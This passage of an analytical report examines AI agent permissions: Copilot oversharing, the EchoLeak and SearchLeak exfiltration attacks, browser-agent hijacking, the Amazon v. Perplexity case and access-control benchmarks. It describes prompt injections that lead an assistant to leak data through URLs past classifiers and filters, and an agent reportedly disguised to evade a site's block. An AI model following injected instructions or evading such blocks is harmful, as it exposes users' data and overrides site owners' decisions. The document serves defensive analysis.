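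These mistakes used to matter less because few people went looking. According to Redmond, companies left permissions "an unmanaged jungle" before Copilot and relied on obscurity for security. Michael Bargury of Zenity told John that companies counted on friction to deter curious employees, but that agents don't get tired or frustrated.

Let Intended(u) be the files that the company means u to see, and Found(u) the files she actually comes across. The files that do the damage are

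Exposed(u) = Found(u) ∩ (Allowed(u) − Intended(u)).

Copilot does not change Allowed(u) or Intended(u), but it makes Found(u) much larger. An ordinary search box does this too, but Brenda would have had to think of searching for "restructuring", whereas she only asked Copilot about her goals.

Although the layoff plan leaked, this is not strictly privilege escalation, because the system had granted Brenda access to the file. There is no faulty check to correct, so somebody has to review the permissions to fix the problem.

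### Surveys by companies that sell the remedy

Three surveys from 2026 give figures on this problem, and a company that sells software for managing Microsoft 365 ran each of them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* reports on a Syskit survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers at British and American organizations with at least 500 employees. In that survey, 33% said they had files shared with "Everyone", and 41% had SharePoint sites open to all staff without restrictions. Only 43% had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools. The magazine's *Over 75% of Organizations Experience Microsoft 365 Governance Issues* reports on a ShareGate survey of nearly 1,800 IT professionals and leaders in nine countries, in which 29% said that Copilot or another AI tool had already surfaced sensitive data it should not have had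 access to.

These figures are survey answers rather than counts of files, and there is reason to doubt that respondents knew the correct answers. In the Syskit survey, 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, but only 4% could have given an auditor a complete report within an hour, and most would have needed a day or more. A site open to all staff is also not necessarily a mistake, since it may hold something like the company's holiday calendar. ShareGate's 29% is more relevant, but it doesn't separate oversharing by people from faults in the AI tools, or sensitive material such as a layoff plan from trivial material.

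*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports on the third survey, by CoreView, which found that two-thirds of organizations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it could expose confidential data. That figure measures how worried security leaders are, not how much data Copilot has exposed.

Measuring oversharing properly would require scanning file permissions at many companies, finding sensitive files that too many people can open, and asking the files' owners whether the access was deliberate. None of these survey figures comes from such a scan. Bargury says his company, Zenity, has seen "many cases" in which agents revealed material information to employees who should not have had it, but he gives no number, and Zenity sells software for policing agents.

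Microsoft itself calls oversharing one of the most common risks for companies adopting Copilot, according to John. This is better evidence that the problem is common, because a seller has little reason to exaggerate a risk of its product, though Microsoft does have some reason to blame its customers' settings. It is not known how often Copilot has shown an employee something seriously confidential.

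Microsoft recommends that companies tighten their sharing settings, make sure every site has an owner, clear out unused sites and look for content that too many people can open. This work is slow, but in the meantime companies can use a feature called Restricted Content Discovery to hide whole SharePoint sites from Copilot.

### Emails labelled confidential

Administrators can also use a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to exclude emails and documents labeled Confidential. Copilot should then skip these items even if the employee asking is allowed to open them, but this exclusion failed in early 2026.

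Customers first reported the problem on January 21, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In a February 3 advisory, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not seem to be affected. By February 10 Microsoft was rolling out a fix. In the article's test of the fix, which used a labelled email about an invented Project Bunny, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Microsoft's public notices did not give the number of companies or emails affected, according to TechInformed.

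As far as anyone has reported, employees were not reading each other's mail, though the headline of ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* could suggest that they were. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* quotes a Microsoft statement that the affected emails were ones the users had written themselves, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see. Copilot stayed within its user's access, but the rule that limits it to less than that access failed.

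Microsoft also claimed that its "data protection policies remained intact", which is harder to accept. The policies may have stayed switched on, but they did not work for those two folders.

The exclusion can help prevent leaks to outsiders, even though an employee loses nothing by seeing a summary of her own email. Without it, Copilot might copy a confidential detail into a document that she then sends to a customer. An outsider might also get instructions to Copilot that make it send the detail out. Researchers had already shown by then that such an attack was possible.

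### EchoLeak: an email from outside

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, privately told Microsoft about an attack on Copilot that started with an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the team's account.

The attacker needs no account at the company and can send the email from any address. The employee who receives it doesn't have to click on anything. When she later asks Copilot a question about her work, its search returns the attacker's email along with internal material, because she has access to both. Instructions in the email lead the model to pick out sensitive information and put it in a web address in its reply. When her browser displays the reply, it automatically contacts that address, which sends the information to the attacker.

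Anything the model had received could leak this way, including earlier messages in the chat and files Copilot had fetched. The researchers got past all three of Microsoft's defenses: a classifier to catch prompt injection, a filter that removed outside links from replies, and a list of sites from which the page could load images. The email was especially hard for the classifier to catch because it read like ordinary instructions to its recipient.

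Copilot stayed within the employee's own access throughout the attack. Ravia calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text gets a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights even when somebody with fewer rights starts it. Copilot is a confused deputy in this sense if the author of the untrusted text counts as the user, as with the Supabase ticket. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) classes the attack as privilege escalation, which is right from the attacker's side, because he began with no access to the company and could end with whatever Copilot had fetched for an employee.

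GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's catalogue entry, lists two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores rate the attack as easy and the loss of confidentiality as serious. Most of the gap comes from a field called scope, which records whether a flaw in one component harms resources that another component protects. Only Microsoft's score treats the flaw as doing so. Microsoft's rating of scope seems better, because a fault in the assistant exposed mail and files that other services were guarding correctly.

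Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, so customers did not have to install anything. The details became public on June 11. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack, and CISA entered "none" under exploitation three days after publication. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it affected a product in everyday use, not that data was stolen from a real company.

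Ravia wrote that, as far as the team knew, administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some circumstances. A company that uses these options gets less use out of Copilot, because employees often want help with outside messages.

Willison (2025) attributed EchoLeak to what he calls the lethal trifecta, the combination of private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. Limiting Copilot to the employee's own access reduces the private data it can reach, but an employee's mailbox and files are still valuable to an attacker. The limit doesn't affect the other two conditions.

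Blocking one way of getting data out of Copilot can leave others open. In June 2026 The Next Web reported that researchers at the security company Varonis had found another attack on Copilot, called SearchLeak. It required the employee to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft domain. Copilot could then treat text in the link as an instruction, search for data the employee was authorized to see and put it into outgoing requests, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its servers, and ThaiCERT knew of no attacks that used it. Keeping outside email away from Copilot would not have stopped this attack, because the instruction came in through the link.

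### Agents that a whole department shares

Copilot at least stops one employee from reading another's files, but companies also build agents that many employees share. These often run under a single service account with access to everything any of their users might need.

An article that the vendor Wing Security contributed to The Hacker News gives the example of a company of about 1,000 people. Its marketing team uses an agent to analyze customer behavior in Databricks, a platform for storing and analyzing data. The agent has broad access so that it can serve people in several roles. A new employee with deliberately limited permissions asks it to analyze churn, the rate at which customers leave. The agent's answer includes sensitive details about particular customers whose records he can't open himself.

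He didn't use a trick, and he may not have known that the details were off limits. The case has the same structure as the query for everyone's salaries. Wing Security sells a product for monitoring such agents and doesn't name the company, so the story is best read as an illustration.

Somebody gave the agent access to individual customers' records and then let people without that access use it. That was the company's mistake, although the article says that "nothing was misconfigured". The mistake would be hard to find in the logs, because they would show the agent reading customer records, which is its job, but not who had asked it to.

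An agent can also run with the credentials of the employee who set it up. If a sales director shares such an agent with her team, every junior colleague can use it to query the company's systems with her permissions. If a promotion gives her more access, they gain it too. In Syskit's survey, 9% of organizations let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it. Only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access, so some of the others may not have known which permissions their agents inherited.

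A shared agent can run under each user's own identity. According to Microsoft, Copilot works this way when it calls a data agent in Fabric, Microsoft's platform for company data. If the marketing agent did the same, the new employee's question would run with his own permissions and the customers' details would stay hidden.

He might then get no answer, because the churn rate has to be calculated from records he can't read. He probably needs the rate for his job, so the company could keep the service account for one narrow function that returns monthly percentages and no names, as in the example of the kettle. The function should not report on very small groups, because the churn rate for a single village might describe one customer.

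### The user's access or less

In *AI Agents Security*, a post on a programming blog, Ayende argues that developers should treat the model as the user instead of trying to make it behave. The agent is an untrusted outsider with the same access as the person it represents. In Ayende's online shop, it can read the customer's own invoices and learn whether an item is in stock, but not how many there are. To change anything, it has to go through the same business rules as everyone else. If a customer gets the agent to request a neighbor's orders, the request fails just as it would if she had edited a web address to try to see them. Ayende concludes that the agent can do no damage that the user couldn't do alone.

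Readers objected in the comments that other people's text could hijack the agent. For example, an instruction hidden in a product review might make it buy something the customer didn't want. Ayende replied by separating risks to the user from risks to the system. If a caller persuades a grandmother to buy gift cards for a grandson supposedly in jail, she has a problem but her bank does not. The bank would have a problem if the same trick worked on its teller.

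Limiting an assistant to the user's own permissions works well for a shop, where a customer's permissions cover only her own affairs. Ayende's argument is weaker in an office, where an employee's permissions cover her employer's data. Copilot is then in the same position as a bank teller, and a risk to the user is also a risk to the system. One commenter raised this exception, giving bank representatives and human resources staff as examples.

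In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, Immuta's chief information security officer, argues that an agent should count as a "lower-trust" identity and not automatically receive everything an employee is authorized to see. He says agents find ways to do a task that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions, such as through an interface the employee never meant to use. He also wants an agent's permissions to expire when the work is finished.

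Ayende mentions one difference between agent and user, the agent's greater speed, but treats it as unimportant. That may be right for an online shop, but it is wrong for overshared files, which were protected mostly by the time it took to search for them.

The table applies both positions to the cases above.

| Case | Agent has the user's access | Agent has less than the user's access |
|---|---|---|
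| New employee asks about churn | Customers' details stay hidden | The same |
| Layoff plan on a site open to all staff | Copilot can find it | Copilot can't find it if the company has excluded the site |
| Labelled email in the user's Sent Items | Copilot may summarize it | Copilot should skip it, though in early 2026 it did not |
| Outsider's email with hidden instructions | Anything Copilot has fetched can leak | Only what Copilot may still fetch can leak |

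Scott's position does better in the last three rows, but he has a commercial interest in it. Immuta sells software for controlling access to data, and would gain if companies decided that their existing permissions were not enough for agents. It would also benefit from his prediction that at least two major companies outside the AI sector will have a critical AI-related incident within 18 months, and he doesn't define "critical". Microsoft's own controls also support the case for less access. Its documentation presents the user's permissions as the limit, yet Microsoft lets companies hide sites and labelled files from Copilot even when the user can open them.

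Deciding which access to take away from Copilot is harder. Scott admits that a security chief often doesn't know whether data is appropriate for a task, but that the data's owners do. A rule based on labels is easy to apply but crude. The manager writing the layoff plan may want Copilot's help with that file most, but if she labels it Confidential, as she should, the rule hides it from her Copilot too. Giving Copilot a token for each task that carries only some of the user's rights would avoid this but needs more preparation.

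For overshared files, a simpler default might give a company much of the benefit. Copilot would search only the files that an employee has opened or that someone has shared with her by name, and would search more widely only if she asked. With this default, Brenda's question about her goals would not have turned up the layoff plan. A nosy colleague could still ask for the wider search, so the company would have to correct its permissions anyway. Employees would also miss some useful documents they didn't know existed, and finding those is one of the main reasons to buy Copilot.

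That default would do little against EchoLeak, because the files an employee has opened are the ones most worth stealing. Restricting what Copilot can do with the data makes more sense against this attack. When a search returns a message from outside the company, Copilot could leave confidential files out of the same answer. Its replies could also be blocked from loading anything from an outside server, directly or through another Microsoft service. Microsoft had tried to enforce the second restriction and missed a route, but it is still the better one to insist on. Few answers about a project need an image from an outside server, so employees would hardly notice the restriction.

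## Browser agents: logged out, logged in, and the site's consent

Copilot searches one company's files, and that company's administrators can restrict which ones it can open. A browser agent is a model that operates a web browser by reading pages, clicking and typing. It can reach every site where its user is logged in. Each site sets the user's permissions without regard to the other sites, and nobody administers all of them together.

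### One browser, many sessions

Customer 512's browser holds cookies from the online shop, her mail provider, her bank and every other site she hasn't logged out of. When an agent clicks a link in that browser, the browser attaches that site's cookie just as it would if she had clicked, so the agent needs no password.

If L is the set of sites where user u has logged in, the agent's reach is

Reach(agent, u) = ⋃ Allowed(u, s), for all s in L,

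where Allowed(u, s) is everything u may do on site s. A request to compare kettles involves two or three sites, but while the agent works on it, its reach includes her bank.

Browsers keep sites apart with the same-origin policy, which prevents code from one origin (roughly, one web address, such as the shop's) from reading another origin's pages. A recipe site's code can't read the customer's mail, even though the cookie that would open her mailbox is in the same browser. But the policy restricts only the code in web pages. The browser still has to allow the customer to read a number in her mailbox and type it into her bank's site.

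A browser agent, like its user, can carry information between sites that the same-origin policy keeps apart. When the agent reads a page in one tab, the text becomes part of the model's input, and the model can then write a tool call that types something in another tab. The browser carries out two ordinary actions on two sites, but the information passes between them through the model's input, which the policy doesn't cover. A stranger who can write on one of the sites, for example in a comment, may be able to use the agent to reach the others.

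In August 2025 Brave reported that instructions hidden in a web page could take over the assistant in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, when a user asked it to summarize the page. The assistant would then act in the user's other accounts. Perplexity issued a fix, which Brave later said was incomplete. Brave makes a competing browser, so it had a commercial reason to publicize the flaw. Still, the danger comes from combining outside text with the user's open sessions, so every company that builds a browser agent has to deal with it.

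### Atlas without the user's cookies

OpenAI released Atlas, a browser built around ChatGPT, in October 2025. Before turning on its agent, users saw a warning that attackers might "take actions as you on logged in sites", according to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025). The University of Sydney article *OpenAI Atlas browser comes with safety risks* (2025) accused OpenAI of shifting the burden of safety onto consumers. That is partly fair, because a user who reads the warning still can't tell which pages contain hidden instructions, but OpenAI also restricted the agent itself.

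ChatGPT can't act in Atlas until the user chooses agent mode. In Comet, as Zenity Labs points out, the model decides when to start acting, and the user finds out from the reasoning it displays. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent can't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or reach other apps and files on the computer. Willison quotes a further restriction that bars the agent from using saved passwords or autofill data.

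These limits protect the computer and the stored passwords but not open sessions. If the user is logged in to her mailbox, the agent can read her mail even though it can't read her password.

Logged-out mode protects the user's logged-in sessions. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent in this mode uses none of the cookies already in the browser and enters an account only if the user specifically approves. It therefore starts with an anonymous visitor's access to every site. Hidden instructions can still mislead it, but they can't make it open a mailbox for which it has no cookie. OpenAI's security chief, quoted by Willison, recommended this mode for any task that doesn't require action inside an account, but the user has to remember to choose it.

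Keeping an agent logged out limits what it can do. In an example on OpenAI's launch page, a parent who is taking the children to the beach asks ChatGPT to "grab the usual beach-day stuff". A logged-out agent can find sunscreen, compare prices, read public reviews and check opening hours, but it can't look up which sunscreen the family bought last summer or put it in the parent's own basket. Anything involving an order, a message or an appointment needs a login.

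A logged-out agent still has somewhat more access than a stranger. It has whatever the user typed into the prompt, which may include her address or travel dates, and a hostile page could contain a request for them. Some internal company sites also require no login from computers on the office network, so an agent running on an employee's laptop could open pages that nobody outside the building can see. An agent can also exceed an anonymous visitor's access, as one of OpenAI's did in June 2026 when it opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal.

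### One login at a time

A user can also let the agent log in to some sites and not others, and Axios describes a control for this in Atlas. A customer could have the agent compare kettles while logged out everywhere, then approve a login at the shop she picks. From then on, a hostile product review could affect her account at that shop, for example by changing the delivery address or adding something to the basket, but not her mailbox or bank.

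This suits errands with a clear destination, but works less well when she doesn't know at the start which accounts the agent will need. To rearrange a trip, the agent might have to find the booking in her mail, change it with the airline, and then move a meeting in her calendar. She'd have to approve three logins, and by the end the agent would have access to all three accounts at once. Ending each login when that part of the job is done would be safer, though the agent would still have what it read in her mail in its context while using the airline's site.

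OpenAI and Google also make their agents stop at certain points. Atlas's agent pauses on sensitive sites, such as financial ones, to make sure the user is watching. Chrome's agent needs the user's explicit approval to make purchases or use banking and medical sites, according to *Google explains how Chrome secures agentic AI features with human oversight guardrails*. Users therefore can't leave the agent to work alone, at least for those steps.

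How much she gains depends on which sites count as sensitive. The list should include webmail as well as banking, because her mailbox receives password reset links for nearly everything else she uses. A request for approval must also show the details an attacker would want to change. If a purchase prompt names the kettle and the price but not the delivery address, she could unknowingly approve delivery to a stranger.

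### Chrome's lists of sites

In December 2025 Google said it planned to protect users of the agent it was adding to Chrome with both deterministic and probabilistic defenses. A deterministic defense is ordinary code that blocks an action no matter what the model writes, while a probabilistic one relies on a model's judgment and will sometimes be wrong.

The deterministic part of Chrome's security architecture for agents is called Agent Origin Sets. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* explains that each task has one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may both read and act. The browser enforces these lists. TechCrunch's *Google details security measures for Chrome's agentic features* quotes Google as saying that the browser can avoid sending the model any data from outside the readable set. The check then happens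 before the model receives any data, as it does in Copilot's search.

This restores some of the separation that an agent otherwise removes. Suppose that a user has logged in to 20 sites. An agent that can read and act on all of them could carry data from any one to any other, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 possible routes. If the agent may read r sites and act on w of those, the number of routes falls to

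w(r − 1).

If the agent reads two review sites and fills a basket at one shop, r is 3 and w is 1, so there are two routes, each from a review site to the shop. Neither starts at her mailbox or bank.

A site on the read-only list can still receive some data, although the count assumes it receives none. The address that the browser requests can carry data out, as in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, so the browser also has to control which addresses the agent may open. Google's other safeguards include URL monitoring, which may help.

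The lists offer little protection when the attacker's text, the private data and a way to send that data out are all on one site. A webmail page has all three, because the stranger's message, the rest of the inbox and the "send" button share an origin. A user who asks the agent to answer her mail has to put that site on the list where the agent may act. OWASP's email assistant, which forwarded an inbox to an attacker, would have stayed within its list.

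As with the database assistant's permissions, the lists should come from the user's request, not from anything the model reads afterwards. But some requests don't identify the sites. "Find out why my parcel is late" could involve the shop, the courier, the mailbox or the card company, and Chrome would have to add sites during the search or stop.

Google's probabilistic defense is a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each action the agent proposes. It receives only metadata about the action, not the web content that might have prompted it. 9to5Google reports that the critic vetoes an action that doesn't serve the user's stated goal. The agent must then make a new plan, and Chrome returns control to the user after repeated failures.

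A critic that doesn't see web pages is much harder to deceive, but it also has less information for judging the agent's actions. If a user asks for a summary of a page and the agent proposes to open her mailbox, the critic can detect the mismatch without reading the page. But if she tells the agent to deal with her inbox, sending an email is a plausible step, and the critic may not be able to distinguish a reply she would want from one that a stranger's message dictated. The critic is likely to work best on the narrow requests for which short lists of sites already give good protection.

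The table compares the designs, supposing that the agent has read a page with hidden instructions and follows them.

| Design | What the attacker can still use | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in everywhere | Every open account | Nothing |
| Logged out | Public pages and whatever she typed in the request | Any task that needs an account |
| Logged in to chosen sites | The accounts she chose | Tasks whose sites she can't name beforehand |
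| Pauses and approvals | Steps that need no approval, and any she approves by mistake | Leaving the agent to work alone |
| Lists of sites to read or act on | The sites on the lists | Open-ended searches across many accounts |

A sensible default would be for the agent to browse logged out and log in to a single site when the task needs an account there. Most of a shopping request, for example, is comparing products, which needs no account. The site lists are more useful for tasks that combine several accounts, because the agent has to be logged in to all of them.

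When Atlas launched, Willison wrote that the risks of such products felt "insurmountably high". He worried that talk of layered defenses would give people false confidence, since an attack that has become harder may still succeed. His objection has more force against the critic and OpenAI's training against injection than against browsing logged out, because injected text cannot supply the missing cookie.

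OpenAI and Google gave these accounts in late 2025, and either company may have changed its controls since. Comet reached Android and iOS in 2026. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* reports on a case from late 2026 in which users allege that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page they visit, even when the relevant setting is off and they haven't opened the assistant. Such addresses can contain search terms or account numbers. If the allegation is true, limits on what the agent may open would not have kept that information from Perplexity.

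### Amazon and Comet

All of these designs protect the user from strangers. Amazon, however, objected to the Comet agent being in its customers' accounts even though those customers wanted it there.

Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the appeals court's opinion, sets out how Comet shops:

1. The customer asks Comet's agent, called the Assistant, to find a product on Amazon.
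2. The Assistant takes screenshots of what her browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The Assistant follows them in her browser, which contacts Amazon from her own computer.

If the user has logged in, Amazon's server treats requests from her session as hers. Browsers normally send each site a user-agent string, a short text that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the Assistant, so Amazon couldn't easily distinguish the Assistant's requests from those of a customer using the mouse.

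Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed to use the store, and it repeated this afterwards. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released a version that got around it within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string after Amazon found a way to block the Assistant.

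Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, arguing that its trespass was no less unlawful because it involved "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity had received an earlier demand from Amazon to stop, which it described as bullying. It also said that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they don't look at its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. Amazon sells advertising and launched agents of its own in 2025, and Perplexity's shopping agent would be much less useful without access to Amazon.

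### Whose permission counts

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against computer hacking that Congress first passed in 1984. It is primarily a criminal statute but also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorization, or beyond the authorization it had,
3. and thereby obtained information
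4. from a protected computer, a category that includes any computer used in interstate commerce,
5. causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

It also sued under a similar California law.

On the second element, Amazon argued that a customer's permission does not count as the site's. It had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court decided in 2016. Power Ventures combined people's contacts from several social networks and, with its users' cooperation, had promotional messages sent through Facebook. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under that ruling, a platform may revoke a third party's access even when users have willingly shared their credentials, and a company that continues after a cease-and-desist letter is acting without authorization.

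Perplexity argued that the Assistant acts with its user's rights because it is software with no intent beyond the user's instructions. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at Amazon's checkout without anyone saying that Apple has broken into Amazon. Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, whereas the Assistant navigates the store itself on instructions from Perplexity's servers.

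The underlying question is whether a customer can hand her login to a program. Hardy's capabilities could be handed over like this. Amazon treats a login as permission for the customer herself, which she can't extend to another company's software once Amazon has objected.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California ordered Perplexity to stop entering customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She thought the decision was close, but found strong evidence that Perplexity entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) dates the order to March 9. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, paused it about a week later, as Weld (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's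 Amazon Shopping*.

### The customer went through the gate

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order because Amazon was unlikely to prove the first element of the statute, that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so the court treated it as a tool and asked who had used it to enter Amazon's computers. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. They received screenshots from the customer's computer and returned instructions, which her browser carried out. Smith concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason.

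The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in 2016 had assumed access without discussing it. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. They reasoned that if Perplexity's conduct were a crime, customers who used Comet might be guilty of aiding it, which Congress was unlikely to have intended.

Amazon's main claim therefore remains undecided. The court never reached the question of authorization, so it didn't decide whether a customer's permission is enough. It also left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other law, or under the CFAA if different evidence showed that it controlled the Assistant in a way that gave Perplexity access to Amazon's servers. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, a note from the law firm ZwillGen, interprets the decision to mean that a developer isn't automatically responsible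 for what an agent does, even if the developer built it and supplies its instructions.

The court's reasoning depends heavily on where the software runs. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own data center and had customers log in there, the agent would do the same shopping with the same permission. But Perplexity's computers would be contacting Amazon's, and the argument that won the appeal would no longer fit the facts. The ruling gives developers a legal reason to run agents in the browser on the user's own computer, where an agent can also use the user's other logged-in sessions unless the developer prevents it.

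Amazon also argued that Comet was a security risk and said that several researchers had confirmed this. Perplexity said that it had dealt with the risks and that Amazon's own expert had admitted he couldn't fully replicate them. The court called Amazon's argument weak, partly because only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. But the court was deciding whether Amazon needed immediate protection, not whether Comet was safe to use. An attack that starts on one site and ends in a customer's mailbox could seriously harm the customer without affecting Amazon.

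### Back to the district court

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10 and left its August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns which computers contact Amazon, because the August ruling depended on that.

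Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim would avoid the difficulty Amazon met on appeal, because the people using the site would be working for Perplexity.

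By December 1, 2026, the judge had dismissed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the mobile assistant does part of its browsing on Perplexity's servers instead of the customer's device, that would explain why these claims survived. No court has yet decided after a full trial whether Perplexity broke the law.

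### Agents that say what they are

The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon did so against Muse, a Meta assistant that can shop for its users. Amazon asked Meta to remove it from Muse, and after Meta declined, Amazon began blocking the agent on September 20, 2026. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice saying that an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to.

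Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. The two statements are compatible, though Constantin treats Meta's as an answer to Amazon in advance. Meta can store a password that the model never reads. Hiding the password from the model prevents a hostile page from extracting it, but doesn't limit what the agent can do once it has logged in.

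Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because a delivery app places orders through its own business, whereas Comet works in the customer's existing account. A customer could also ask a friend to log in and order for her, probably without Amazon ever knowing.

A site that can't recognize an agent has to let it do everything the customer may do. If the agent identifies itself, the site can restrict it instead of blocking it. For example, the site could let the agent search and fill a basket but let only the customer pay or change the delivery address. This would protect her even if an attacker used a product review to take control of the agent.

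A user-agent string is a weak way to arrange this because the software chooses its own, and an agent can pass as Chrome by copying Chrome's. A site that blocks every agent that identifies itself therefore mostly rewards agents that don't. Developers would have more reason to identify their agents if doing so earned them restricted access, but Amazon has so far offered no such access to Comet or Muse.

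## Experiments on who should check the permission

Some part of the system has to check each request against the agent's permissions. The model can do this if the developer includes the rules in its input. Ordinary code can also check each tool call after the model writes it, or hide a tool from the model until the task requires it. The rule in the patient portal's system prompt failed, but this is weak evidence about models in general because the portal used one small model and the rule didn't name the patient. Researchers have tested all three arrangements more thoroughly.

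### Models that read the rules

OrgAccess, a set of test cases from 2025, gives a model a description of an employee's permissions and a request from that employee. The model must decide whether the employee gets full access, partial access or none. The cases are synthetic and use 40 types of permission, such as limits on regions, budgets or outside vendors. Easy cases involve one permission, medium cases three and hard cases five.

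GPT-4.1, among the strongest models tested, had F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.86 on the easy cases, depending on which of the three answers was correct. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses an answer or gives it when another is correct. On the hard cases GPT-4.1 scored between 0.25 and 0.27, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as badly. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), a study that reuses the OrgAccess cases, describes the result as evidence that even strong models struggle when several access rules interact.

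The models sometimes ignored a stated limit and sometimes misjudged what a permission covered, for example by failing to recognize that Texas is in the United States. They also answered "partial" too often when the rules called for a yes or no.

However, the scores on the hard cases are suspiciously low. Random guessing among three equally common answers would score about 33%. Mistral Small 3.1, which generated the cases and their expected answers, got only 22% of the hard ones right when tested on them. Experts reviewed the hard cases and corrected about 750 of the 20,000, but many of the remaining answers may still be debatable, which may explain part of the drop in scores from easy to hard cases.

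*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more dependable answer key. Its test has 21,502 cases across 53 databases, and each case pairs a question with a role. The model receives the question, a description of the database and a list of the columns that the role may read or change. It must either write a database query or refuse. Code determines the right decision by comparing the columns used in an expert's reference query with the role's permissions.

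In one example, a sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average sales revenue per employee. The obvious query joins the sales table to the employee table, which the analyst isn't allowed to read. The model should refuse, but it will write the query if it doesn't take the analyst's permissions into account.

The table shows how often five models wrote a forbidden query and, after the slash, how often they refused a permitted one. Fei and colleagues added roles to Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, which are existing collections of database questions. Spider is generally the easiest for models and LiveSQLBench the hardest.

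| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% / 2.0% | 10.5% / 0.7% | 17.8% / 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% / 3.0% | 7.7% / 1.8% | 13.3% / 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% / 2.1% | 21.2% / 0.9% | 35.3% / 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 2.1% / 2.4% | 8.8% / 1.4% | 26.8% / 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coder | 33.6% / 0.6% | 49.9% / 0.1% | 45.2% / 2.8% |

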